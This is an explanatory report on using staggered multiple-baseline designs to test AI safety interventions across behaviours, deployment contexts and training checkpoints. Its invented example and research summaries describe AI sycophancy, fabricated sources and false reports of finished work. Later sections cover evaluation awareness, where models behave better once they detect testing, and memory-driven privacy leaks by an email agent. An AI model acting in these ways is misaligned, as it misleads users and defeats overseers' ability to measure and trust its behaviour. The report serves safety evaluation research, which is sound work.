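# Multiple-baseline designs for testing AI safety interventions across behaviours, deployment contexts and training checkpoints

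## What a multiple-baseline design is

In a multiple-baseline design, a researcher tracks several things, introduces the same change to each at a different time, and checks whether each one shifts when the change is introduced and not before. Behavioural scientists use the design mostly with one person or a few people, when a randomised trial with hundreds of subjects is impractical or would not answer their question. It also suits AI safety, where a developer often has a single model and wants to know whether a particular safety measure improved its behaviour. The developer can stagger the measure's introduction across different behaviours of the model, different products in which it runs, or copies of it from different points in training.

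### Before and after

Suppose a team's AI assistant too often agrees with users who are wrong. The team adds a rule against this to the assistant's written instructions, repeats its tests a week later, and finds that the rate of bad answers has dropped from 40% to 12%. The rule probably caused the drop, but the underlying model's supplier may have shipped an update that week, or someone may have replaced the judge (the model or person that scores the outputs) with a more lenient one. Either change could have produced the same drop.

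Researchers who study single cases write this comparison as AB, where A is the baseline, the measurements before the intervention, and B is the measurements with the intervention in place. Measuring many times in each phase helps distinguish an effect from random variation. *Single case designs*, a textbook chapter on trials of this kind, gives the example of someone who gets 2 items out of 10 right before therapy and 5 afterwards, which could be random variation. Kelemen, Jhangiani and colleagues (2023), in *Single-Subject Research Designs*, describe the usual remedy, which is to wait until the behaviour is fairly steady before changing anything, so that a later shift stands out. A long baseline also reveals a trend that was already under way, such as a rate that had been falling for weeks before anyone wrote a rule.

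A long baseline can't separate the effect of the intervention from the effect of something else that happens at the same moment. *Single-Case Experimental Designs to Evaluate Novel Technology-Based Health Interventions* gives the example of a programme to help people stop smoking that starts just as the price of cigarettes goes up. However many days of smoking the researcher records before and after, the two effects can't be told apart. *The Single-Case Reporting Guideline In BEhavioural Interventions (SCRIBE) 2016 Statement* therefore reserves the word "experimental" for designs with stronger controls than AB.

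### Taking the intervention away again

The classic fix is the reversal design, or ABAB. The researcher records a baseline, introduces the intervention, withdraws it and introduces it again, waiting each time for the behaviour to settle. Kelemen and colleagues illustrate it with a pupil named Robbie, from a study by Hall and colleagues. The share of time Robbie spent studying was low at first, rose under the treatment, fell when the researchers withdrew it, and rose again when they brought it back. An outside event could explain this pattern only if it had come, gone and come back on the researchers' timetable. Each change of phase is one chance to see the effect, so AB has one, ABA two and ABAB three. Guidelines in the field require at least three, according to *Randomized Single-Case Experimental Designs in Healthcare Research*.

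A reversal is easy when the intervention is a rule in an assistant's instructions. The team deletes the rule, reruns the tests to see whether the rate climbs back towards 40%, and then restores the rule.

Sometimes, though, the researcher cannot undo the change. *Randomized Single-Case Experimental Designs in Healthcare Research* gives the example of a pacemaker, which a surgeon can't take out to see whether the patient's dizzy spells return. Teaching can't be undone either. *Single case designs* quotes a historical review by Mirza and colleagues, which says these back-and-forth trials suit interventions that "act and cease to act quickly", but points out that speech therapy is successful only if its effects last after the sessions end.

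If a behaviour persists after the intervention is withdrawn, the result is ambiguous. Suppose a pupil keeps studying after his teacher stops praising him for it. The praise may have had a lasting effect. Or, as Kelemen and colleagues note, it may never have been the cause, and his parents may have started rewarding good grades at about the same time. AI training raises the same difficulty, because a model that has learned a behaviour in training keeps it when the training stops. The team can reload an older copy of the model, but if it has trained the model on other things since, the older copy lacks those too, and the comparison no longer isolates the effect of the intervention.

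At other times withdrawal is possible but would hurt someone. If a treatment has reduced how often a child injures himself, it would be unethical to remove it just to watch the injuries come back. The parallel for an assistant with real customers would be to switch off a working rule against false reports of finished work, and let customers rely on those reports, in order to prove that the rule had been working. (On a test copy that no customer touches, this objection mostly disappears.)

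### The design and its parts

In a multiple-baseline design, the researcher repeats the test by introducing the intervention once in each of several cases, at staggered times, and never has to withdraw it.

Kelemen and colleagues describe a 2009 study by Ross and Horner of an anti-bullying programme. At each of three schools, the researchers followed two pupils who regularly bullied others and counted each pupil's aggressive acts for ten minutes a day at lunch recess. They started the programme at the first school after two weeks, at the second after four, and at the third after six. Each pupil's count dropped shortly after the programme started at that pupil's school. A holiday or a change in the weather might explain the drop at one school, but a coincidence of that sort would have had to happen three separate times to explain the drops at all three.

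Each school in that study is a tier, which is one place that the researchers measure repeatedly and that gets the intervention at its own time. A tier's phase change is the moment it moves from baseline to intervention, and the lag is the gap between two tiers' phase changes. A session is one round of measurement, which in this study is a day's ten minutes of watching.

Slocum, Pinkelman and colleagues (2022) note in *Threats to Internal Validity in Multiple-Baseline Design Variations* that textbooks tend to describe the design without defining it. They define it more strictly than most, as a single-case experiment with several baseline-to-treatment comparisons whose phase changes differ in calendar date, number of days in baseline and number of sessions in baseline. They require all three differences because each guards against a different rival explanation.

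The researcher then makes two kinds of comparison. A within-tier comparison is between a tier's measurements after its phase change and those expected from its own baseline. An across-tier comparison checks whether the tiers still in baseline stayed flat while another tier got the intervention. Ideally, in words that *Randomized Single-Case Experimental Designs in Healthcare Research* quotes from an earlier text, "change occurs when, and only when," the researcher directs the intervention at the tier in question. Comparing tiers on the same date requires a concurrent design, in which the researcher measures all the tiers together over the same calendar period. In a nonconcurrent design, the researcher measures each tier on a separate schedule, perhaps months apart from the others.

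Tiers are traditionally different people (as with the bullies), different settings for one person, or different behaviours of one person. As an example of settings, *Randomized Single-Case Experimental Designs in Healthcare Research* describes a hypothetical patient with claustrophobia whose therapist treats the fear of crowds first, then of narrow spaces, then of windowless rooms, while measuring all three from the start. As an example of behaviours, *Single case designs* reproduces a 2020 study in which Swain and colleagues worked with adolescents in the youth justice system. For one adolescent, they targeted two spelling skills and then vocabulary in successive blocks of sessions, and scores on each skill showed no upward trend until its block began.

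*Single case designs* gives the key feature as a staggered start across at least three points in time. Researchers usually don't fix those points beforehand, and move on to the second tier only after seeing an effect in the first. Some choose the dates at random instead. *Randomized Single-Case Experimental Designs in Healthcare Research* reanalyses a trial of video therapy for eating disorders in which five patients were each given a random starting day between day 15 and day 36. The days drawn were 17, 19, 22, 27 and 28.

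### Where it comes from and who uses it

The name "multiple baseline" goes back to Baer, Wolf and Risley (1968), in *Some current dimensions of applied behavior analysis*, a paper in the first issue of the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis* that set out what the new field should be. They wanted research on behaviour that matters to society, in the places where it happens, and they saw that this made proof harder. Experimenters in a laboratory can switch a behaviour on and off repeatedly, but a school or a family may not allow such reversals. They also argued that reversals stop working over time, because applied work aims at behaviour that people value. Other people reward that behaviour once it appears, and eventually it no longer depends on the experimenter.

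They therefore proposed the multiple baseline as an alternative for behaviour changes that a researcher could not or should not reverse. The experimenter measures several responses over time, applies the intervention to one of them, and sees it change, perhaps with little or no change in the others. The experimenter then applies the intervention to a second response that has not yet changed, instead of undoing the first change as the reversal technique would require. If the second response changes at that point, the first change looks less like a coincidence. The experimenter repeats this with the remaining responses, one at a time.

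Multiple baselines became the standard single-case design. *Characteristics of single-case designs used to assess intervention effects in 2008* (Shadish and Sullivan, 2011) coded all 809 single-case designs in 113 studies from 21 psychology and education journals. Slocum and colleagues report that, in that review, multiple baselines made up 79% of the single-case literature, 54% alone and 25% mixed or combined with another design. They also cite a review by Smith that found single-case studies in 143 journals, from education to pain management, and put multiple baselines at 69%. These are shares of single-case research only, and popularity is weak evidence of rigour, but the figures suggest that researchers in these fields often work with changes they cannot or would rather not reverse.

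Teaching is a clear example of an intervention whose effects cannot be reversed. *Problem-appropriate diagram instruction for improving mathematical word problem solving* staggered its lessons by type of problem, because students who had learned to draw the right diagram were expected to go on drawing it. Performance rose only on the expected types, directly after the matching lesson, and the study needed no separate control group. Researchers can also combine reversal and multiple-baseline designs. *A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Lancioni and colleagues of eight adults with severe disabilities. The study introduced and withdrew a technology-based programme of stimulation, and also varied the length of each phase from person to person.

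### What a team can change in an AI system

This report focuses on three kinds of intervention. A system prompt is the text that a developer places before every conversation with a model, and a system-prompt rule is one instruction in it, such as never to cite a source that the model cannot confirm. As a model runs, it represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to these activations to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. Neither intervention changes the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training.

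A fine-tune does alter them, because it is further training on chosen examples. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, studied whether automated alignment researchers could devise such training to reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards). The strongest methods reduced the failures they targeted. However, the automated researchers had to improve several safety benchmarks at once instead of staggering the training across behaviours. When one round of training targets every behaviour, none stays in baseline for comparison.

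In AI work, tiers can be behaviours or deployment contexts. Deployment contexts are the separate settings in which people use the same model, such as a customer-service chat and a coding tool. Tiers can also come from training. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. A team can start a branch from a checkpoint, which continues training under changed conditions while the original run goes on as before.

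Two queries on a preprint server and one on the open web turned up no AI safety study that uses the multiple-baseline design by name, but that is far too little searching to conclude that none exists. The nearest result, *Alignment Backfire* (2026), tested safety instructions for groups of AI agents using the more familiar method of comparing separate runs under different conditions. One phase of its third study crossed four versions of the instructions with two languages and ran each combination 15 times, for 120 simulations in all. Each run had a single condition, so there was no change of condition to stagger.

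### An invented example

This report uses the following example throughout; the example and its numbers are invented. A team tests one assistant over 20 sessions. In every session it runs 200 prompts for each of three behaviours: agreeing with users' false claims, fabricating sources, and reporting work as finished when it isn't. The intervention is a system-prompt rule that forbids one named behaviour and specifies what to do instead. The team writes one such rule for each behaviour and adds one rule at each of sessions 6, 11 and 16. Each rule stays in place for the remaining sessions.

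| Behaviour | Rule added at | Sessions 1–5 | Sessions 6–10 | Sessions 11–15 | Sessions 16–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with false claims | Session 6 | 40% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Fabricated sources | Session 11 | 30% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| False reports of finished work | Session 16 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 8% |

This is one experiment because the rules all take the same form. If the team had used a rule for the first behaviour, a steering vector for the second and a fine-tune for the third, it would have three separate before-and-after comparisons, each of a different intervention.

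Each row of the table is a tier, and the lag between neighbouring tiers is five sessions. In the first row, agreement with false claims drops from 80 prompts in 200 to 24 when the team introduces the rule for that behaviour. The other two behaviours, fabricated sources and false reports, do not change in sessions 6 to 10. A model update at session 6 could in principle have caused the first drop, but only if it did not affect the other two behaviours. Explaining their later drops would then require two more coincidences, at sessions 11 and 16.

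In real data, chance would move each figure from one session to the next, with a standard error of up to about three and a half percentage points at 200 prompts a session and rates like these. The table also assumes that a rule against one behaviour doesn't affect the other two, which often won't be true of a language model. By session 16 no behaviour is still in baseline, so the team can compare the third behaviour's drop only with that behaviour's own earlier rates. A control tier, which is a fourth behaviour measured throughout and never treated, would provide the missing comparison.

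## Why staggered timing supports a causal claim

In the invented example, three behaviours improved at sessions 6, 11 and 16, which is exactly when the team added a rule against each. Anyone who concludes that the rules caused the improvements is relying on four premises:

1. A stable baseline predicts what the next measurements would be if nothing changed.
2. Just after the phase change, the measurements depart from that prediction.
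3. The same departure recurs in other tiers, at other times.
4. No single outside cause could have produced all of the departures.

The team can use its own data to check the predictions and any departures from them. But it may not know about the events that determine whether one outside cause could explain all the results. Most of the theory of the design deals with that problem.

### The premises in the invented example

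Agreement with false claims stays near 40% in sessions 1 to 5, so the natural prediction for session 6 is also 40%. With 200 prompts a session, chance would rarely move the rate by more than seven points. If the rate had instead fallen by three points a session, from 52% to 40%, and that trend continued, it would go from 37% in session 6 to 25% in session 10 without any rule. A team that compared only the averages of the two phases would then attribute the drop from 46% to 31% to a rule that had no effect.

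The actual rate at session 6 is 12%, 28 points below the prediction. The timing of the drop also matters, because a system-prompt rule is in force from the first conversation that includes it, so any effect should appear at once. If the rate had stayed at 40% until session 9 and then fallen, the team would have to consider whether something else that happened in the meantime caused the drop. This check is much weaker for interventions that work slowly. Slocum and colleagues warn that a gradual effect, as might occur when someone is learning a complex skill, may be impossible to distinguish from a change that would have happened anyway.

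Even a large and prompt drop in one tier is only a "potential treatment effect". The causal case gets stronger when the drop recurs in other tiers, as it does for fabricated sources at session 11 and for false reports of finished work at session 16. If false reports had fallen at session 13, three sessions before the team added the rule against them, the team would have learned that something else can change these rates and would have had to reconsider what caused the other two drops.

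One outside event might still have caused all three drops. A model update at session 6 could explain the later drops only if parts of its effect arrived five and ten sessions late. But if the team had added its rules at sessions 6, 7 and 8, a single update that the supplier rolled out over three days might have produced all three. Slocum and colleagues require a lag long enough that no one event could plausibly produce the change in more than one tier. They don't specify a number because the right lag depends on the study. Here the team would need to know how long its supplier takes to roll out an update.

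### Three kinds of rival cause

Slocum and colleagues sort outside causes by whether their effects depend on elapsed time, the number of sessions or the date. A different kind of lag between the intervention's start points controls for each type.

| Rival cause | Its effect depends on | What must differ between tiers | Invented case with an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maturation | Elapsed time | Days in baseline | The assistant's stored notes on its users pile up |
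| Testing and session experience | Number of sessions | Sessions in baseline | The assistant remembers earlier test conversations |
| Coincidental events | Calendar date | Date of the phase change | The supplier updates the model |

Maturation covers anything whose effect builds up over time, independently of the study. In people it includes growth, schooling and social interaction. The resulting change can be sudden, as when a toddler starts to walk after months of growth and practice. Researchers guard against it by giving the tiers baselines of different durations. Maturation might produce a change after 5 days in one tier, but it is unlikely to do so again after 10 days in another tier and 15 in a third, each time just as the intervention began. A model with fixed weights doesn't mature in this sense, though the product around it can change, for instance as a team adds documents to the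 library the assistant cites.

Testing and session experience covers the effects of taking part in the measurement, such as practice on the test or the presence of an observer. These effects build up with the number of sessions rather than the number of days, so the tiers need baselines with different numbers of sessions. An assistant can learn from the test prompts only if it keeps a memory across conversations or its developer uses the test conversations in training.

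Coincidental events happen on particular dates, so spacing the phase changes far enough apart helps guard against mistaking the effects of those events for effects of the intervention. For a person, such events include an injury, a divorce or a new work schedule, and for an AI system the obvious one is a model update.

These categories are deliberately broad. Kennedy, a critic of the paper, argued that maturation hardly matters in a study lasting days or weeks, because people develop slowly. Slocum, Joslyn and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting an Analysis of Threats to Internal Validity in Multiple Baseline Designs*, reply that by maturation they mean any cause that works through elapsed time, including causes nobody has thought of. Researchers can guard against such causes by varying the length of the baseline, without having to identify them.

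The same reasoning applies to measurement faults. Kennedy raised the case of observers who gradually change how they score what they see. Slocum and colleagues reply that observers might lose accuracy in the weeks after their training (an effect of elapsed time), through scoring session after session (an effect of sessions), or because of something that happened on one particular day (an effect of date). The three lags cover these effects. In AI testing the judge takes the observer's place, and an update can change a judge model overnight just as it can change the assistant.

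A study can have one kind of lag without the others. Most published studies give the timing of their phases only in sessions, which Slocum and colleagues show can mislead. Two phase changes may be three sessions apart, but if the researchers run up to three sessions a day, both changes may fall on the same day. An AI team could do this without noticing, because a script can run all 20 sessions in an afternoon. The baselines would still be 5, 10 and 15 sessions long, but the phase changes would be only an hour or two apart, and an update that took the afternoon to reach every server could explain all three drops. Slocum and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report, for each tier, the days and sessions in each phase and the number of calendar days since the previous tier's phase change.

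Smith, Kronfli and Vollmer (2022), in *Commentary on Slocum et al. (2022)*, argue that all three lags are not always necessary and that researchers can sometimes give every tier the same number of baseline sessions, provided that the phase changes fall on different dates. Their example is a course that teaches therapists to carry out an assessment procedure. Therapists are unlikely to start doing the procedure correctly just from being tested on it, so longer baselines would waste time. They also point to a 2021 study in which Lehardy and colleagues used videos to teach 24 people to make publication-quality graphs in Excel. The study had no staggering across participants, but Smith and colleagues find it convincing because the effect was clear, repeated many times and in line with earlier research.

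Slocum and colleagues accept that studies with equal baselines can be worth doing, but would call them "quasi-multiple baseline designs" and expect the researchers to argue explicitly that no plausible rival cause remains. Slocum has seen repeated testing affect people's reading in a study of this kind. Smith and colleagues' position is reasonable for an assistant without memory, since the model is the same after fifteen sessions as after five. But extra baseline sessions are easy for an AI team to run, and they protect against session effects elsewhere, such as in the people who review the outputs.

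### What the untreated behaviours add

The reasoning so far uses within-tier comparisons, which follow one behaviour at a time along its row of the table. An across-tier comparison instead compares different behaviours over the same sessions, down a column. In sessions 6 to 10, agreement with false claims was down while the other two behaviours stayed flat. Concluding from this that the rule, rather than a model update, caused the drop assumes that an update would have changed all three behaviours.

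That argument assumes that an outside event would reach every tier and affect each in much the same way. Either assumption can be false, even in a well-run study.

Whether an event reaches every tier depends on what the tiers are. One person's illness affects only one tier if the tiers are different people, as does a change of staff in one classroom if they are different settings. Slocum and colleagues generalise that the across-tier comparison cannot detect events that happen within just one tier, whatever distinguishes the tiers. In the invented example, all three behaviours belong to one model, so a model update would reach them all. But the team may well use separate scoring instructions for each behaviour. If someone rewrites the instructions for scoring agreement with false claims, the other two rates will stay flat whether or not the rule had an effect.

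An event can also reach every tier but change only one. Slocum and colleagues imagine a group home that switches to peanut butter sandwiches for lunch. Every resident eats them, but only those with a mild allergy behave differently afterwards. In another example, bullying on the morning bus upsets a child for the first hour of the day, so it affects the setting that the researchers measure then but not those they measure later. An AI supplier could easily cause something similar by releasing an update meant to make its model less sycophantic. The update would reach all three behaviours in the invented example but might reduce only agreement with false claims.

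There is some evidence that tiers respond unevenly. Slocum and colleagues point to the many multiple-baseline studies in which an intervention worked in some tiers and not in others. Researchers choose their interventions and tiers in the hope of consistent effects. A coincidental event isn't chosen this way, so its effects are likely to vary even more across tiers.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that before looking at the other behaviours the team thinks there is a 20% chance that an outside event caused the drop at session 6, and that the other behaviours would certainly stay flat if the rule caused it. Seeing them flat lowers the 20% to 11% if half of the outside events that could cause such a drop would leave the other behaviours flat, and to about 1% if only one in twenty would. The team can't tell which figure is nearer the truth, because it never finds out about the events that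 left no trace in the untreated behaviours.

A change in an untreated tier is much more informative than the lack of one. If fabricated sources had fallen to 14% at session 6, five sessions before the team added a rule against them, the team could no longer confidently attribute the first drop to the first rule. An update might have caused both drops, or the first rule might have also affected fabricated sources, even though it didn't mention them. The across-tier comparison requires outside events to affect multiple tiers and the intervention to affect only the treated one, a tension that Kazdin and Kopel pointed out in 1975. Slocum and colleagues conclude that researchers should value the comparison mainly for revealing problems with a causal claim, and should count a lack of change in untreated tiers as only weak support for it.

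### Do the tiers have to run at the same time?

The forty-year dispute about nonconcurrent designs is also mainly about how much weight the across-tier comparison deserves. In a nonconcurrent design, researchers can still compare one tier's tenth baseline session with another's to look for effects of elapsed time or practice, but they can't compare two tiers on the same date. That is a serious loss if the across-tier comparison is the main protection against coincidental events, but not if repeated within-tier comparisons give most of the protection.

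Baer, Wolf and Risley leaned towards the within-tier view in 1968 and barely mentioned the untreated responses. Slocum and colleagues trace the opposite view to a 1976 textbook by Hersen and Barlow, which described only the across-tier comparison. Hersen and Barlow reasoned that the evidence for a treatment came from the behaviours that hadn't received it, and they judged the design considerably weaker than one that withdraws the treatment.

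Two papers in 1981 argued for nonconcurrent designs for practical reasons. Watson and Workman observed that clients with the same problem rarely arrive at a clinic at the same time, so they proposed starting each client's baseline on arrival and varying its length across clients. Hayes (1981), in *Single Case Experimental Design and Empirical Clinical Practice*, wrote for working therapists and thought good clinical decisions already followed much the same logic as these experiments. A therapist who takes measurements before and during treatment collects a series of AB comparisons, whose baselines will inevitably differ in length. Hayes conceded that such a series offers no check across clients on the same date but, as Slocum and colleagues report, he thought the logic "does not really require" one, because the repeated within-tier comparisons deal with coincidences.

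Textbooks are more critical of the nonconcurrent design. Johnston and colleagues (2020) call it "inherently weaker", and Barlow and colleagues (2009) would use it only when the standard design isn't feasible. Cooper, Heron and Heward (2020) object on more theoretical grounds. They describe baseline logic as prediction, verification and replication, where verification means seeing an untreated tier stay flat while another tier changes. They argue that the nonconcurrent design lacks the verification step because its tiers aren't measured on the same dates.

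Slocum and colleagues reply that a flat untreated tier verifies little, for the reasons above, and would replace verification with contradiction. Researchers use a baseline to make a prediction, the data after the phase change contradict it, and the same thing happens in other tiers. Slocum and colleagues complain that none of the textbook authors has answered the arguments from 1981. They also see an advantage in running tiers at different times, because researchers who treat one person in March and another in September, in different cities, have much less reason to fear that a single event affected both. They conclude that nonconcurrent designs can support inferences just as strong as those from concurrent ones.

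The journal published five commentaries on the paper, and four accepted that nonconcurrent designs can be rigorous. Kennedy disagreed, maintaining that these designs fail to control for many coincidental events and that control comes from measuring the tiers at the same time. In the passages that Slocum and colleagues quote, he asserts this more than he argues for it, and they say he identifies no flaw in their reasoning.

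Horner and Machalicek (2022) take a more moderate position that is harder to answer. In *Honoring Uncontrolled Events*, they agree that nonconcurrent designs deserve a higher status, but hold that concurrent ones give more control and should remain preferred. Kratochwill, Levin and colleagues (2022) come to much the same view in *Examining and Enhancing the Methodological Quality of Nonconcurrent Multiple-Baseline Designs*. Measuring the tiers together seems wise if it reveals even a few coincidental events.

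Horner and Machalicek support their view with a story about three classrooms. Researchers introduce a social skills programme to one classroom at a time, starting with Classroom A in October, then B in November and C in January. The researchers don't know that the three teachers are sharing the only copy of an enjoyable new social studies course. Each teacher happens to start the course just as the social skills programme reaches that classroom. Behaviour improves in all three rooms, and the researchers wrongly credit the social skills programme. Horner and Machalicek argue that a concurrent design would have revealed the mistake.

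Slocum and colleagues answer that a concurrent design would have produced the same misleading graph. If the researchers had measured all three classrooms continuously from October to February, Classroom B would still have shown no change until November and Classroom C none until January, because that is when each got the course. The example depends on three perfectly timed coincidences, which would mislead any design that relies on three demonstrations of an effect, including ABAB.

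This reply seems right about the story as told. But the three coincidences aren't entirely separate, because one course passed from room to room accounts for all three improvements. Only the match in timing remains a coincidence, and it would be less surprising if teachers and researchers both liked to start new things at the beginning of a month.

The rejoinder also lists drawbacks of relying on the across-tier comparison. It can make researchers overconfident. Researchers who run their tiers together often leave only one to three days between phase changes, because they don't want to keep anyone waiting for treatment, whereas a nonconcurrent design can leave weeks or months. The comparison works best when all the tiers are exposed to the same events, but shared exposure also allows one event to affect every tier. Only the lag between phase changes then protects the study from such an event,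 and Slocum and colleagues argue that if the lag is long enough to be trusted, the within-tier comparisons are already sufficient.

Measuring the tiers in step is also demanding. Strictly, every tier must have its fourth session before any tier has its fifth, and so on, and researchers need to take the most care around each phase change. If one pupil is ill for a week, they may have to stop measuring the others.

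Some of these difficulties are minor for an AI team. A script can run the prompts for all three behaviours in every session, with none missed through illness. On a test copy, the team can also leave weeks between phase changes without keeping customers waiting. Shared exposure is a bigger problem, because every update to a model applies to all of its behaviours. Running the tiers at different times on the same continually updated service would only partly separate their exposure.

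Outside the methodological literature, the older view still affects practice. Smith and colleagues note that the What Works Clearinghouse, a US federally funded initiative that sets standards for evidence, required concurrent tiers in its 2020 handbook. They agree with Slocum and colleagues on the logic but suggest using concurrent designs where possible, at least until other fields know the arguments better. Researchers who run nonconcurrent studies are also cautious. *The Effects of Video Visual Scene Displays on the Symbolic Communication*, a study of preschool children with neurodevelopmental disabilities, describes the nonconcurrent design as widely accepted in its area but possibly less able to rule out some rival causes. *Improving Use of Social Communicative Gestures by Children with Autism* concedes that readers may see only a series of AB comparisons, because its participants' baselines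 hardly overlapped in time.

### The odds of three coincidences

Both sides of the dispute assume that three well-timed coincidences are unlikely, and we can estimate how unlikely. Suppose the rules in the invented example did nothing, and each behaviour dropped because of one chance event that was equally likely to come at any of the 20 sessions. The chance that the event for agreement with false claims came at session 6 is 1 in 20, and the chance is the same for fabricated sources at session 11 and for false reports at session 16. If the events are independent, the chance that all three came at those sessions is 1/20 × 1/20 × 1/20, or 1 in 8,000.

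Christ (2007) makes this argument in *Experimental control and threats to internal validity*, a review which concluded that nonconcurrent designs can deal with coincidental events, though they may be more prone to losing participants partway through. Smith and colleagues reproduce his table of probabilities. Christ counts the gaps between measurements rather than the measurements, since a change can only show up between one measurement and the next. With 6 measurements there are 5 gaps, so the chance of a match is 20% in one tier and 4% in two. With 21 measurements and three tiers, it is the same 1 in 8,000. (By this count, the 20 sessions of the invented example have 19 gaps, which gives 1 in 6,859.) Supporters of nonconcurrent designs like the calculation because it doesn't require the tiers to run at the same time.

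The figure is the probability that coincidences alone would line up with the team's schedule, given one suitable event for each behaviour. It is not the probability that the rules don't work, which also depends on how plausible it was beforehand that such rules would work.

The calculation also assumes that events fall at random in time and that no event affects more than one tier. Slocum and colleagues consider it a useful rough guide but warn against treating the results as precise, because the timing of real events depends on the calendar. People may behave differently on a Monday after a weekend, or at the end of a school term.

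Staggered start dates can still coincide with an AI supplier's update schedule. Suppose the team runs one session each working day, starting on a Monday, and adds its rules at sessions 6, 11 and 16, which are all Mondays. If the supplier ships updates only on Mondays, a drop caused by an update can only appear at session 6, 11 or 16, since session 1 has no earlier measurement to compare with. The chance that such a drop coincides with the new rule is then 1 in 3 for each behaviour and 1 in 27 for all three, even if the updates are independent of each other. A staged rollout, in which one update changes a different behaviour each week, would make a match on all three more likely. The team could reduce the risk by adding its rules at sessions 6, 12 and 18, which fall on different weekdays, or by drawing the dates at random.

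Effects that build up with time or practice violate the assumption. If a practice effect always appears after five sessions, and every tier has five baseline sessions, then every tier will change just as the intervention begins, and the chance of a match is 100%. Slocum and colleagues therefore apply Christ's calculation only to coincidental events, and don't accept it as grounds for giving every tier a baseline of the same length.

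A team with three separate failures to fix also needs to know whether each rule worked. The 1 in 8,000 is the chance that all three drops are coincidences. On the same assumptions, the chance that at least one event lands on its phase change is 1 − (19/20)³, or about 14%. The staggered pattern can therefore be strong evidence that rules of this form work in general, while leaving much more doubt about whether the rule against fabricated sources did anything. Measuring every behaviour in every session helps with that narrower question. False reports are still in baseline at session 11, so if they had fallen along with fabricated sources, the team would have had good reason to check what else happened that day.

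## When an AI system needs this design and when a simpler test will do

The strongest objection to using multiple-baseline designs in AI safety is that they solve a problem many AI teams don't have. Behavioural scientists often have to compare one period of a person's life with another, because a person can't receive a treatment and go without it at the same time. A team that holds a model's weights can instead run the same prompt on two copies of the model, one with a new rule in the system prompt and one without it, and then reset both.

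### What a side-by-side test can do

In the invented example, the team needed 20 sessions to introduce and follow up its three rules. It could test the rule against agreeing with false claims in an afternoon. It would send each of the 200 prompts twice, once with the rule and once without, with all 400 requests in random order. If the rates were again 12% and 40%, the difference would be 28 points, with a standard error of about four. A trend or an outside event would be unlikely to explain that difference, because both conditions would have run on the same model over the same few hours.

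Comparing runs with and without the intervention is enough when four conditions hold. The weights and the software that runs them must stay fixed, so that every request reaches the same system. The model must keep no memory between runs, because a reply given with the intervention could otherwise affect a later reply given without it. The judge must stay fixed, so that it scores all replies by the same standard. The tester must have full access to the system, to add or remove the intervention at will, check that the other three conditions hold, and keep a copy for anyone who wants to repeat the test. When all four hold, neither the date of a run nor its place in the order can affect the result, so staggering the start of the intervention would only add delay.

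Randomising the order of requests lets a team use the test on some systems that change while it runs. Suppose the supplier updates the model halfway through the 400 requests. About half of the requests in each condition will run before the update and half after, so the update can't bias the comparison towards either condition. The team only needs to be able to request both conditions over the same period. This is usually possible with a system-prompt rule, even when the model runs on a supplier's servers, so the team in the invented example could probably have tested its rules without staggering them.

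A multiple baseline is then useful only when the tester can't run both conditions at the same time from the same starting state, or when a result from a frozen copy doesn't carry over to the system people use.

### Training that continues

A model's weights change at every step of training. If a team adds examples of honest answers to the training data, the examples take effect over many steps, while the model is also learning from the rest of the data. Any improvement that would have happened without the examples is a form of maturation, with time measured in training steps. A switch between training stages is more like a coincidental event, since it happens at a particular point and can change many behaviours at once.

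Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that someone is testing it, can change during training. A model that detects a test may behave better in it than elsewhere, so the measured rate of a bad behaviour could fall while the rate in ordinary use stayed the same.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) tracked models' awareness of being tested across the training stages of Olmo3, a family of open models. A judge model scored three replies to each of 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark, on a scale from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (adapting strategically to the test). In the larger of two Olmo3 models, the share of replies scoring above 0 was 0.9% before any fine-tuning, 3.4% after training on example answers, 3.8% after training on preferences between answers, and 6.1% in the final version trained to reason. In the smaller model, the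 share rose from 0.5% to 3.7% after training on example answers and then levelled off.

The rise in the larger model came entirely from replies that scored 1, for "weak or ambiguous" signs. Replies with explicit or strategic awareness fell from 0.5% to 0.1%. But a model's replies may be a poor guide to what it has recognised. Heidari and colleagues could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activations of all six models they studied, and these readings barely predicted which replies would mention a test.

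Suppose the team adds its honesty examples when the first fine-tuning stage begins, and agreement with false claims falls. The examples may have worked, or the model may have become better at recognising tests. Comparing two copies of the finished model can't distinguish these explanations, because both copies have had the same training. The team needs a second training run without the examples, which may be affordable for a small model but too expensive for a large one. Branching from a saved checkpoint is cheaper.

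### Agents that remember

An agent is a model that carries out tasks using tools. Many agents now write notes to themselves and read them in later sessions, and their behaviour can change as these notes accumulate. The change counts as maturation if the notes come from ordinary use, and as an effect of session experience if they come from the tests.

Memory of earlier, harmless conversations can change an agent's behaviour a lot. *The Memory Trap* (2026) compared agents in fresh sessions with and without such memory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's weaker poems 21% of the time without memory and 55% of the time when it remembered conversations with users who wanted emotional support. Agents that remembered users who had been hurt by uncritical praise erred the other way and invented flaws in sound arguments. An assistant's rate of agreeing with false claims could therefore drift up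 or down depending on who had been using it.

Plotting an agent's failures over time doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because the agent's tasks change too. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email agent on 1,867 emails from the mailbox of an employee of Enron, the American energy company, dated January 2000 to August 2001. Violations such as leaks of private information accumulated over the period, even for an agent with no memory. Enron was heading for collapse, and the emails were becoming more numerous and more sensitive.

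Al-Tawaha and colleagues solved this by going back to a side-by-side test. They saved the agent's memory after every 200 interactions and ran the same 40 prompts against each saved copy, without letting the agent write anything new. They also ran every prompt with no memory, and counted a violation only if it appeared with memory and not without. The rate still tended to rise as memory grew. On two invented streams of office work, it reached roughly 30% to 50% for memory systems that search widely through old material, and often stayed between 10% and 20% for one that favours recent material. (The harder prompts came from cases that had already caused violations in a pilot, so these are not estimates for everyday use.)

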